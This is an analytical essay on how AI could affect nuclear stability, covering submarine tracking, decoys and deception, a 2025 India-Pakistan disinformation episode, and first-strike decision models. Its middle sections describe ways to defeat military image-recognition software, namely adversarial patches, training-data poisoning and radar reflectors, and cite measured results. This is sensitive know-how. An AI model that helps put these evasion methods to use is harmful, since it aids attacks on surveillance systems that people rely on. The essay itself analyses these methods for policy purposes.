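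*Prospects for Game-Changers in Detection Technology* (Brixey-Williams, 2020) listed trends that could help those searching for submarines, including more sensor platforms, better signal processing and easier continuous observation. The recent sonar tests and underwater drones show that all three have continued.

Even so, Stefanick concluded in 2025 that American ballistic-missile submarines at sea are "essentially invulnerable" and will probably remain so for at least 20 years. He found no demonstrated technology that could track submarines from space with enough detections, few enough false alarms and frequent enough coverage. Those 20 years end in about 2045, before the decade in Bradbury and colleagues' forecast, although Stefanick expects the submarines to stay secure beyond that.

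A breakthrough could also be absent from the public evidence. The United States kept much of its success in tracking Soviet submarines secret for decades, and a navy that learned to find its rival's submarines today would have good reason to do the same.

### Sensor numbers, power and communication

Fetter and Sankaran calculate that American submarines could patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still have targets in Russia within range. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area continuously would take about 3.8 million of them. With twice the range, it would still take about 950,000.

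Fewer sensors could search the area if they moved. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that scanning all of it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones. But a submarine travelling at 10 km/h can cover 240 kilometres between daily scans. False alarms would be another problem. If the drones made one false detection for every 10,000 patches of 79 square kilometres, they would report about 380 submarines a day that weren't there, compared with perhaps ten real ones.

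A hunter could instead try to follow each submarine with drones, but these would soon run out of energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large underwater drone with an improved power source. It could travel 560 kilometres at 19 km/h, or about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, which would take about 12 days. Nuclear submarines can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines give drones a longer range but are noisy. A small nuclear reactor would need so much quieting equipment that the drone would approach the size and cost of a submarine.

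Drones could follow a submarine in relays, each handing over to another before its energy ran out. They would have to communicate, but radio doesn't work over useful distances underwater. Stefanick assumes they could signal by sound over 10 kilometres, which would need a source loud enough for the submarine to hear. Because nobody would know where the submarine was going, drones would have to wait every 10 kilometres across its patrol area. For an area of 10 million square kilometres, this means about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. The number depends on how far the drones can communicate, so giving them more energy would not reduce it much.

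Slow communication also limits what AI can do with the data. Sensor fusion works better on weak signals when the software can compare raw data from many sensors, but wireless underwater links can carry only a little data. Each sensor could instead process its own data and send only the time and place of a detection, although the system would then lose faint signals that might have been convincing in combination. Seabed cables can carry much more data, but a navy can lay and protect them far more easily near its own coast than in the middle of an ocean.

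### Large fleets and small ones

The United States benefits most from the size of the oceans. Its submarines are probably the quietest in the world, and they can sail almost directly into the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia and China mostly keep theirs in "bastions", seas near home that they can defend with aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. The newest Russian submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, but bastions are much smaller than an ocean, so longer detection ranges would help a hunter more there than in the open ocean.

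Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines would take to find five ballistic-missile submarines in an area of 3 million square kilometres. He unrealistically assumes that the hunters know which part of the bastion each target is in, detect everything within 10 kilometres without false alarms, and face no opposition. Even then, they would need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding each target. After 60 days, the chance that they had found all five would be about 10%.

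If better processing doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the same calculation would give about a 45% chance after 60 days. An increase that large would worry a government in a long conventional war, but it would not make a sudden disarming strike possible, because the hunters would have to keep tracking every submarine they found until they had found the rest.

Following each submarine from the moment it left port could remove the need to search for it later. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, recommended doing this to Chinese submarines in 2018. He told Congress that they were not loud enough for the United States to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines have to pass through places such as the Miyako Strait or the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Fetter and Sankaran think quantum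 magnetic sensors could be useful at such chokepoints, even against submarines too quiet for ordinary sonar.

Detecting a single submarine matters most against a small fleet. Britain and France each have four ballistic-missile submarines and normally keep at least one at sea. When only one is out, an enemy that followed it from its known home port would threaten the country's entire force on patrol. AI that slightly improved detection would therefore be more dangerous just outside the port than in mid-ocean. But near the port, the defender can also use its own sensors, drones and patrol aircraft to look for anyone lying in wait.

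## Can AI help the side that is hiding or deceiving?

Navies and air forces can use AI to search for hidden weapons, but their opponents can use it to keep those weapons hidden. Edward Geist, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, makes the fullest case for this in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He argues that AI may thicken the "fog of war", the uncertainty commanders face, because deception can improve as fast as detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with the fear that very advanced AI could make a disarming strike possible.

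### Geist's argument

Geist begins with a record of failed predictions. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and in the spring of 2026 American and Israeli officials could not agree on how many launchers Iran had left. According to Çise Karadeniz's review of Geist's book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, in Insight Turkey, Geist traces the same ambition back to SAGE, an American air-defence computer network of the 1950s. Geist thinks these disappointments have deeper causes than immature technology.

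One cause is unreliable data. Lin (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains that an analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore. More data cannot supply that theory, because the new data may also be false. Suppose a satellite image shows a launcher leaving its base, but a radio message suggests it is still inside. Ten more messages would settle the question only if the crew were not deliberately sending false ones.

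Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Extra data can rule out some explanations of what the sensors detected, but it also increases the number of possible combinations. For example, if two satellite images show the same ten lorries, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the lorries in one with those in the other (10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1). Standard software can find the best match without trying them all. A third image raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion, and no known method is guaranteed to find the best one quickly in every case.

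Lin praises the book but has two reservations about this step. The theoretical result concerns the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. Software can also find an approximate answer much faster than a perfect one. These objections are serious because working systems already rely on approximation. But an opponent can make the problem harder on purpose, and an attacker trying to destroy every launcher cannot accept many errors. An earlier article, *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), argued that a deceiver can also exploit the approximation shortcuts themselves.

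The most persuasive argument that AI can help the hiding side is that a country has complete data on its own launchers and can test its disguises against simulated attacks, while its rival has to build tracking software from partial data, some of it deliberately false. Geist and Blumenthal describe how a country could use AI and this advantage to build an automated deception planner, which they call a "fog of war machine". It might use two programs that improve in response to each other, one producing fakes and the other trying to distinguish them from real examples. The method is best known for generating faces of people who do not exist, but Geist and Blumenthal think it could also produce convincing sensor readings of military targets. According to Insight Turkey, Geist's version of the machine would also use fake radio traffic, objects built to confuse recognition software, and false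 data inserted during an operation.

Geist and Blumenthal suggest that the planner could arrange decoys, radio signals and real equipment into a scene that neither software nor a human analyst could interpret. This might be enough for a country protecting its missiles, even without a believable false story, because an attacker who can't tell what is happening has no reliable list of targets.

The hider knows its own launchers but not its rival's sensors and software, so it may spend years perfecting a disguise against a recognition system its rival doesn't use. The seriousness of this problem depends partly on how easily a trick that fools one system will fool another.

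### Ways to mislead image-recognition software

The oldest method is a physical decoy, such as an inflatable launcher or a lorry with a false missile tube. Decoys can fool people as well as software, as the Americans found in 2026 when Iran's dummy launchers confused their count.

A second method works because recognition software does not necessarily use the features a person would. Some of the patterns of light and colour it relies on have little to do with the object itself. Someone who can run the software, or a similar program, can search for a pattern that sharply lowers the software's score for "vehicle". Researchers call a printed version of such a pattern an adversarial patch. If the patch is placed on the roof of a lorry, a person would still see a lorry, with a strange poster on its roof.

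Such patterns often work on software other than the program used to design them. Fetter and Sankaran cite experiments in which researchers built their own substitute for a system they could not inspect, designed misleading images for the substitute, and then fooled the original with them. Defences have a poor record. In 2020 a group of machine-learning researchers defeated 13 recently proposed ones. Still, every known attack has a defence that stops it, and nobody has found an attack or a defence that always works.

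An opponent can also corrupt the training data. If it inserts mislabelled images, the software may learn to classify a certain launcher as a crane, or to ignore any vehicle carrying a particular mark. The opponent needs access to the data or a good guess about where the developers collect them, but the flaw can stay unnoticed until a war. Jamming is a cruder method, in which a transmitter masks the radar echo with noise. This hides the launcher, but the searcher can infer from the noise that someone is hiding something.

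China's armed forces are preparing to use several of these methods. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) report that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed an opponent's systems poisoned data, and to swamp its computers with noise. The law does little to prevent such deception. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) describes military deception as a legitimate method of warfare, subject to generally narrow prohibitions.

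Software can also fail without deliberate deception. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile-defence system. Fetter and Sankaran note that the system needed eleven software changes to work against these missiles, and a disarming strike would leave no time for such changes.

### What experiments have measured

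*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides the best outdoor evidence that patches can work against overhead cameras. The researchers put printed patterns on and around three cars and filmed them from above. The patterns reduced the software's confidence that it was looking at a car by 25% to 85%. A patch on the roof of a white car cut that confidence by about 80% when parked in shade on a side street, but by only about 25% in a sunny car park.

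A lower score hides the car only if it is too low for the software to report. If the software reports anything that scores above 0.5, and the car would normally score 0.9, an 80% cut lowers the score to 0.18 and the software no longer reports the car. A 25% cut lowers it to about 0.68, which is still high enough to be reported.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports no such success. The researchers fixed patches about 1.2 metres square to a Jeep, laid others on the ground, and had a drone film the Jeep driving around a property in the California desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tried four versions of the recognition software. The patches had worked when the researchers pasted them into images on a computer, but outdoors they did not work as intended in any frame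 of the video.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the problem was scale. In one computer test, shrinking the patch or the image by about a tenth eliminated the effect. Scale may also explain much of the difference between the two studies. Du and colleagues varied the size, angle and brightness of their patches while designing them, so the final patterns would tolerate such changes. Hartnett and colleagues mostly did not, and when they trained one patch to tolerate changes in size, the results did not improve. Hartnett and colleagues also flew their drone higher than the cameras in the earlier tests. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), which reuses Du and colleagues' outdoor results, puts those cameras at 40 to 60 metres.

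The method looks much better in Woo and Lee's own tests, which were run on a computer, than it does outdoors. A roof patch designed to fool the detector reduced a standard accuracy score from 56% to 6%. But a patch with a random pattern reduced it to 20%, so much of the damage came from covering part of the car. Woo and Lee also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the software, and they tested only one detector, an older design.

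None of these tests closely resembles a satellite search for a nuclear launcher. In an image with half-metre resolution, a patch the size of a car roof would cover only about four pixels, too few to hold a complicated pattern. A launcher, being much bigger than a car, could carry a bigger pattern, but its crew would have to keep the pattern clean, visible and undamaged in all weather. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which develops patterns closer to ordinary military camouflage, explicitly does not claim that they would work as physical stealth.

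All the evidence on radar comes from simulations. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated where to put metal reflectors on and around a vehicle so that software would misidentify its radar image. With four reflectors, and full knowledge of the software but not of the radar's viewing angle, they caused a misidentification 69.1% of the time. They note that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on an imaging radar. But people find radar images hard to read, so an analyst might be less likely to notice odd reflectors than a strange pattern on a roof.

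### Several sensors and the cost of decoys

Critics of Geist can reply that a hider has to fool several kinds of sensor at once. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph, but it has no hot engine and reflects radar differently from steel. Ordinary camouflage has the same weakness. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports that the median contrast between camouflaged objects and their surroundings was twice as high in near-infrared light as in visible light.

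*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of small uncrewed boats, illustrates how sensors can check each other. In computer tests, patterns on the hull made two camera systems miss the boat in 18% and 23% of the images where they would otherwise have detected it. The patterns never made the software classify a hostile boat as harmless. When the camera missed a boat, the radar would still be tracking something, so the mismatch would raise an alarm. A radar track with no matching picture stands out at sea, but it would be harder to pick out on a busy road, where the radar would also detect hundreds of innocent vehicles.

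Combined sensors can also be fooled. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that hides people from software using both ordinary and heat-sensing cameras. A vehicle with a large engine is harder to disguise.

A hypothetical force of 100 launchers and 400 decoys shows how much the extra sensors help. If a camera exposes half the decoys, 200 remain. If radar then exposes half of those, and heat sensors expose half of the rest, only 50 remain. But every test also rejects some real launchers. If each of the three wrongly rejects 1%, the attacker is left with 147 targets, of which 97 are launchers, and has wrongly ruled out three launchers. A barrage takes roughly eight warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, so the 50 remaining decoys would absorb about 400 warheads.

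Costs could still favour the finder. Once engineers have written software that recognises a type of decoy, they can copy it to every ground station for almost nothing, while the hider has to rebuild all 400 decoys. Decoys with engines, heaters and realistic radar reflections also cost much more than inflatable ones. But instead of making its decoys more realistic, the hider can make its real launchers look more like lorries or its own cheap decoys. Governments do not publish what a convincing decoy of a nuclear launcher costs, so outsiders cannot tell which side would run out of money first.

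### Fabricated evidence in the India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025

A state can also forge images instead of building decoys. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses a hypothetical case in which synthetic images of rocket launchers at particular places mislead an opponent about how many a country has. Fabrications did circulate during the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, although most of them seem to have been aimed at the public.

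Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India attacked sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two nuclear-armed countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May. False material spread on both sides.

| What circulated | What was behind it | Who repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| A video of Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets | A real press conference with speech altered by AI | Several Indian news outlets |
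| A clip of air defences firing at a jet | The video game *Arma 3* | The Pakistani government's account on X |
| Reports that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi | No such attack took place | Major Indian television channels |
| Claims of a radiation leak after an Indian strike on Kirana Hills, an area linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme | India denied hitting the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak | Mainly social media users |
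| A *Daily Telegraph* front page praising Pakistan's air force | A forgery | Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar |

The investigative group Bellingcat traced the altered video of the spokesman, which had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. It is the clearest case of AI fabrication in the table. Much of the other material did not need AI and consisted of old clips, video game footage or confident claims by television presenters. AI made some fakes easier to make and more convincing, but rumour would have been a problem in this crisis without it.

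At least one forgery reached a senior official. Dar quoted the *Telegraph* page in Pakistan's Senate on 15 May, and the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* then reported that it was fake. Dar was also deputy prime minister and had been closely involved in the crisis, so the episode shows that a forgery could get past the staff of someone near the centre of power. But the page flattered his own side, and he quoted it five days after the ceasefire, so the episode is not evidence that a fake affected the fighting.

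It is not publicly known whether any other fabrication did so, because the two governments' intelligence briefings and military orders remain secret. It is also unclear how much of the material came from state agencies and how much from people seeking attention, or whether the false television reports made it harder for leaders to stop. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) argues that disinformation adds chance and uncertainty to nuclear crises, and that leaders read ambiguous evidence according to what they already believe about an enemy. Johnson acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, and the public record of May 2025 neither confirms nor refutes it.

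The Kirana Hills rumour was potentially the most dangerous, because an attack on a nuclear site could look like the start of a counterforce campaign. But Pakistan's leaders could ask their own people whether anything had hit the hills. A fake about the other side's forces would be harder to check. If a convincing video had shown Indian missile launchers leaving their bases, Pakistani officials would have had to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and informants, perhaps with only minutes to decide.

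### Safer forces, less reliable indicators

Successful deception can protect a second-strike capability by leaving a rival unsure which of several hundred vehicles carry missiles. It also makes an observable indicator unreliable, because the rival can no longer tell whether the launchers have dispersed. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "deception-dominant world", in which countries cannot judge the military balance and so feel less secure. They add that even sincere attempts at openness would lose value, since each side would suspect the other of staging what it reveals.

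Deception can help an attacker as well. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) cites Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which small drones hidden in lorries destroyed about a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. The targets included long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. If ordinary lorries can conceal an attack on nuclear forces, a government has reason to worry about traffic it would once have ignored, and its baseline of normal activity becomes less useful.

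The effect on stability depends on what a country hides. Hiding the locations of 100 declared launchers makes them safer without changing a rival's estimate of how many there are. The START treaty similarly allowed launchers to disperse again after they were counted. But if decoys and forged images leave the rival unsure whether there are 100 launchers or 500, it can no longer put a firm limit on the number and may build more weapons to be safe. Deception about readiness is even riskier in a crisis, because a convoy of decoys sent out to protect the real launchers can look exactly like preparation for an attack.

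## Does it make a crisis more dangerous if nuclear forces are easier to find?

Nuclear war would probably be a disaster even for the side that struck first, so a government that is sure peace will last has little reason to start one, however well it can track its rival's missiles. In a crisis, it may no longer be sure, and would then have to weigh the harm it would suffer by attacking against the risk of waiting.

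### The threshold for striking first

In a RAND paper, *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) analysed this as a choice between striking and waiting. A simplified version needs three quantities. L1 is the loss a leader expects from striking first, L2 is the larger loss from being struck first, and p is the chance that the rival is about to strike. Peace counts as zero loss. The losses measure how bad the leader thinks each outcome would be overall, not only in deaths.

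Striking first costs L1. Waiting costs L2 if the rival attacks and nothing if it doesn't, so the average cost of waiting is p × L2. Striking first looks better only if p × L2 is greater than L1, which means:

p > L1/L2

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". Suppose L2 is 100. If the rival's missiles are so well hidden that a first strike would miss most of them, retaliation would be almost as bad as being attacked, and L1 might be 90. Striking first would then look better only if the leader were more than 90% sure that an attack was coming. If improved tracking lets the strike destroy most of the missiles, L1 might fall to 40, and the threshold to 40%.

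A 40% chance of imminent attack is still very high, so better tracking alone would not make a leader start a war. But much weaker evidence would be enough to make an attack look sensible. Ellsberg worried that if the threshold were low enough, a government might reasonably attack because of the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces.

The threshold also falls for the side whose missiles are exposed, because if it waits and the rival attacks, it now loses most of its forces as well. If its L1 stays at 90 but its L2 rises from 100 to 150, its threshold drops from 90% to 60%, although its weapons are no better than before.

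Ellsberg found the same double effect in a plan to put medium-range American missiles at unprotected, fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would have lowered the American threshold for striking first by making a first strike more effective, and the Soviet threshold by making it more dangerous to wait. They would have added little to American retaliation, because a Soviet attack could easily have destroyed them. He preferred missile submarines and mobile missiles, which could survive an attack without adding much to a first strike.

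### Schelling's reciprocal fear

The chance of an attack depends partly on what the rival fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

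Schelling's first result was that such fears do not build up gradually between opponents who are rational and fully informed. He gave each side a basic chance of attacking for no good reason, through irrationality or a mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. In his example, the threshold for attacking first was 50%. If each side's basic chance is 20%, neither has a reason to attack first, and each knows this about the other, so the danger stays at its basic level. If one side's chance is 80%, the other will attack to protect itself, and the first side, expecting this, will attack as well, so the danger jumps straight to certainty.

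A spiral is possible if fear makes people more likely to shoot by accident. The burglar sees that the householder is nervous, becomes more nervous himself, and frightens the householder further. Governments can create the same spiral even if they stay calm. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely may decide to retaliate on weaker evidence, so that a real attack does not catch it unprepared. This makes it more likely to react to a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may also decide to retaliate on weaker evidence.

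A hypothetical case shows how the spiral and the threshold interact. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5% plus half of the other side's chance. The danger rises from 5% to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and levels off at 10%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, the danger levels off at 50%. At that level, governments with exposed forces and a threshold of 40% would attack, while those with well-hidden forces and a threshold of 90% would still wait. Exposure would probably also strengthen the spiral, because a government that expects to lose its missiles by waiting has more reason to act on weak evidence.

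Schelling therefore wanted both sides to have missile submarines that nobody could find, because a Soviet government that felt safe from attack would have less reason to strike first. He wrote that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, but that Americans perhaps "ought simultaneously to hope that the problem is insoluble".

Around 1970, the US Navy could for a time trail Soviet missile submarines, and no war resulted. This is some evidence that exposure alone is not enough to cause an attack. But it is only one case, and the Soviet Union also had many missiles in silos, so losing its submarines would not have disarmed it.

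### What the threshold leaves out

The assumption that peace brings no loss often fails in the situations that matter most. A government losing a conventional war may expect to suffer badly even if nobody uses nuclear weapons. If we suppose that outcome is a loss of 20, the average loss from waiting is 100 × p + 20 × (1 − p). With L1 at 40, the threshold falls from 40% to 25%.

Leaders have more than two options. They can also disperse their launchers, raise the alert level, send a message or give way. Ellsberg treated "wait" as the best of these alternatives, but some of them change the rival's estimate of the danger. Leaders also don't know any of the three quantities. They have to guess how many of the rival's weapons would survive their attack, because nobody has ever carried out such an attack.

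Trinkunas and Lin point out that a state might launch a first strike on nuclear forces with conventional weapons, expecting its opponent to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons. That expectation, which might be wrong, would lower L1. Some wars might also begin without any such calculation, through an impulsive decision or an officer acting without orders. Ellsberg called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

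### How better knowledge could prevent a war

There is also a serious argument that rivals would be safer if they knew more about each other. Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that they can fail to do so partly because each government has private information about its own forces and willingness to fight, and may gain by lying about it.

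He gives the example of two states dividing $100, each of which would lose $20 by fighting over it. If they agree that each has an even chance of winning, a war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of the $100 can give both that much.

Fearon's main example of such a disagreement is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own untested army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and revealing how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia refused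 to compromise, largely because it thought Japan would not dare to attack.

Satellites and AI could reduce such disagreements by giving both governments similar estimates of each other's strength. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that AI might also help leaders pick out important signals during a crisis, and that spying on computer networks could help them better understand an opponent's intentions.

It is harder to learn how determined an opponent is. In July 1914, the German foreign secretary dismissed Russian threats as "blustering" before Russia had made them, because Russia would have had a reason to threaten whether or not it meant to fight. Fearon argues that a signal is convincing only if a less determined state would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops is one example. Better surveillance could make such actions easier to see, but they would remain dangerous, since they convince partly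 by increasing the risk of war.

Fearon also explains why information is sometimes not enough to prevent war. He describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They understand each other perfectly, but without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. In the $100 example, suppose both states know that whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to each, and no division of $100 gives both of them $60. If exposed nuclear forces create an advantage this large, telling both sides about it does not remove the temptation to strike first.

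### Counting forces and targeting them

Whether transparency helps therefore depends partly on whether it reveals how strong a rival's forces are or where an attacker should aim.

The two kinds of information are often hard to separate. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a treaty that bans a weapon from military bases. To prove they are complying, states would have to reveal where the bases are, which could make the bases targets in a later war. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare. Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, complained that few people in debates about nuclear disarmament asked whether transparency was desirable.

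Treaty inspectors work with the consent of the country they visit, and the same rules usually apply to both sides. Intelligence agencies using AI to track launchers or submarines would work in secret, and perhaps only one side could do it. A navy that learned to follow its rival's submarines could not use this ability to win concessions without revealing it, and the rival would then change its patrols. Japan was in the same position before 1904. If the navy kept its secret, it would know that its rival's submarines were exposed, while the rival would still bargain as though they were safe.

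Tracking a rival's nuclear forces in secret would avoid frightening the rival, but it could also encourage the rival to take risks it would avoid if it knew. If the rival discovered the tracking during a crisis, it would have very little time to adjust.

### How a state might respond to feared exposure

Leaders have to act on what they believe about L1 and L2. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are exposed has as much reason to fear waiting as one whose submarines really are exposed, and it cannot easily check because its rival keeps any success in finding them secret. AI Frontiers argues that governments may change their nuclear forces as soon as they think AI research could expose them, long before anyone has built the sensors. The table gives four possible responses, all but early dispersal drawn from AI Frontiers and from Trinkunas and Lin.

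| Response | How it protects the force | How it could make a crisis worse |
|---|---|---|
| Build more weapons | More of them survive an attack | The rival may build more as well |
| Disperse launchers early | They leave their known bases before an attack | The rival may think an attack is coming |
| Adopt launch on warning | Missiles leave before enemy warheads arrive | A false alarm could start a war |
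| Let commanders fire without new orders | They can retaliate even if the leaders are dead or cut off | More people could start a nuclear war |

Launch on warning raises the threshold, but it also raises the danger. If an attacker expects its rival's missiles to be gone before its own warheads arrive, its L1 goes back up, perhaps to 90. But it also has to consider the chance that its rival will launch by mistake, which increases p.

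Building more weapons is slow and expensive, but it may do less harm in a crisis. Schelling calculated how many missiles an attacker would need to leave its victim with fewer than 100, if each attacking missile had a 50% chance of destroying its target. The attacker would need slightly more than 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. A larger force is harder to disarm, even if the rival can see every missile.

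AI Frontiers doubts that a country far behind in AI could rely on this. In its example, a missile might now cost $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it $10 million, which gives the side building missiles the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the side building interceptors would have the advantage. These prices illustrate a forecast, and the cheaper interceptors would still have to work against real missiles.

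There is some evidence that China and Russia worry that their nuclear forces are vulnerable. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi report that both governments believe the United States is trying to undermine their nuclear deterrents, and say that concerns about vulnerable forces drive arms racing and could lead to unintended escalation in a deep crisis or a conventional war. China is rapidly improving its nuclear forces.

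This supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't show that AI caused any particular change. A government that feared missile defences or accurate conventional weapons would take the same steps. To separate the causes, researchers would need something like an official document or an internal debate that tied a decision to AI-assisted tracking, and public evidence of that kind is lacking for both countries. North Korea is a clearer example of a response to feared attack, since it was already redesigning its missile forces to survive South Korea's Kill Chain, but that system involves much more than AI.

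### Horowitz's theory of confidence

A leader who trusts an AI tracking system too much can also misjudge the threshold. They might put L1 at 40 when it is really 90, and so might attack when the risk of waiting is 50%. Horowitz argues that trust in a new technology often passes through three stages.

The first is overconfidence, when people expect more from the technology than it can deliver. Horowitz thinks AI is most dangerous to nuclear stability in this case, partly because leaders who believe that AI gives them superior surveillance may take more chances in a crisis. He cites experiments in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and sometimes followed its advice when completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

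Accidents and disappointments can then produce a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones already available. An early-warning officer at this stage might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz adds that a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning because it would protect against automation bias.

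With enough experience, people reach calibration, meaning their expectations match what the technology can do. Training can speed this up. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with only a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to be overconfident.

Horowitz describes this cycle as notional. Some technologies skip it, and an accident can send users back to an earlier stage. It is also hard to see how armed forces would become well calibrated about nuclear war. Doctors and pilots can compare a machine's advice with thousands of real outcomes, but there have been very few nuclear crises. Exercises can teach officers how a system performs in simulations, but a real attack may differ from those in ways nobody expects.

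The pace of AI progress also matters. Horowitz thinks the risk of accidents is highest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to adopt AI before it is reliable. Faster progress could shorten that period, but it could also make hidden forces easier to attack. Experts have been poor at predicting the pace. In a 2017 survey he cites, AI researchers expected, on average, that AI would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, but it was proving famous conjectures nine years later.

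Horowitz also argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI. A country that is sure its submarines would survive has little to gain from an automated system that might launch by mistake, but one that fears losing all its nuclear forces in the first few minutes may find such a system more attractive. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, could be more tempted for this reason. If he is right, a state that uses AI to find its rival's forces could give the rival a reason to automate its own.

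However, armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders generally want to control them. Horowitz thinks this makes fully automated warning or launch less likely than many people fear. Authoritarian leaders also like to keep control, but they may favor automation if they trust a machine more than their own officers.

The available cases fit the theory only loosely. American officials have been cautious about using AI in central nuclear tasks, as Horowitz would expect of a country with a secure force. But China, whose nuclear force is much smaller than Russia's, has joined the United States, Britain and France in saying that it will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely more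 on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it adds a factor other than confidence in retaliation. Governments may also act differently in secret from what they promise in public.

Horowitz writes that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" of AI's effect on strategic stability, because governments have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems.

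## What happens to attack warning when software learns what is normal?

A leader deciding whether to strike first or wait has to estimate the chance that an attack is coming. Warning systems supply much of the evidence, and they work on two very different timescales.

Strategic warning comes days or weeks before an attack, from signs that a rival is preparing one, such as urgent maintenance or launchers leaving their bases. Tactical warning comes after launch, when satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and radars track the missiles. A long-range missile fired between the United States and Russia or China takes about 30 minutes to arrive, according to CNA, and one from a submarine can take much less. Carrying out an order to retaliate takes 5 to 15 minutes. In a 30-minute flight, that leaves 15 to 25 minutes for officers to assess the attack and for leaders to confer and decide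 how to respond.

Machine learning has better training data for tactical warning than for strategic warning, because sensors have recorded many real launches from missile tests, space programs and recent wars. Nobody has recorded one nuclear-armed country preparing a nuclear attack on another, so software for strategic warning has to look for departures from normal activity.

### How software learns a baseline

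Suppose analysts want software to watch a missile base. They choose what to measure, such as the number of vehicles outside, the volume of radio traffic and which buildings are lit at night. The software uses months of records to work out the usual range of each measurement, including its daily and seasonal cycles. It then calculates how unlikely each new observation would be on an ordinary day, and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold its operators have set.

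If the base normally has 40 vehicles outside, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 5, then 60 vehicles is four standard deviations above average. If the counts followed a bell curve, a number that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 days. Real counts are less regular. An exercise might bring 60 vehicles every spring, and if the software has only six months of records, they might not include one.

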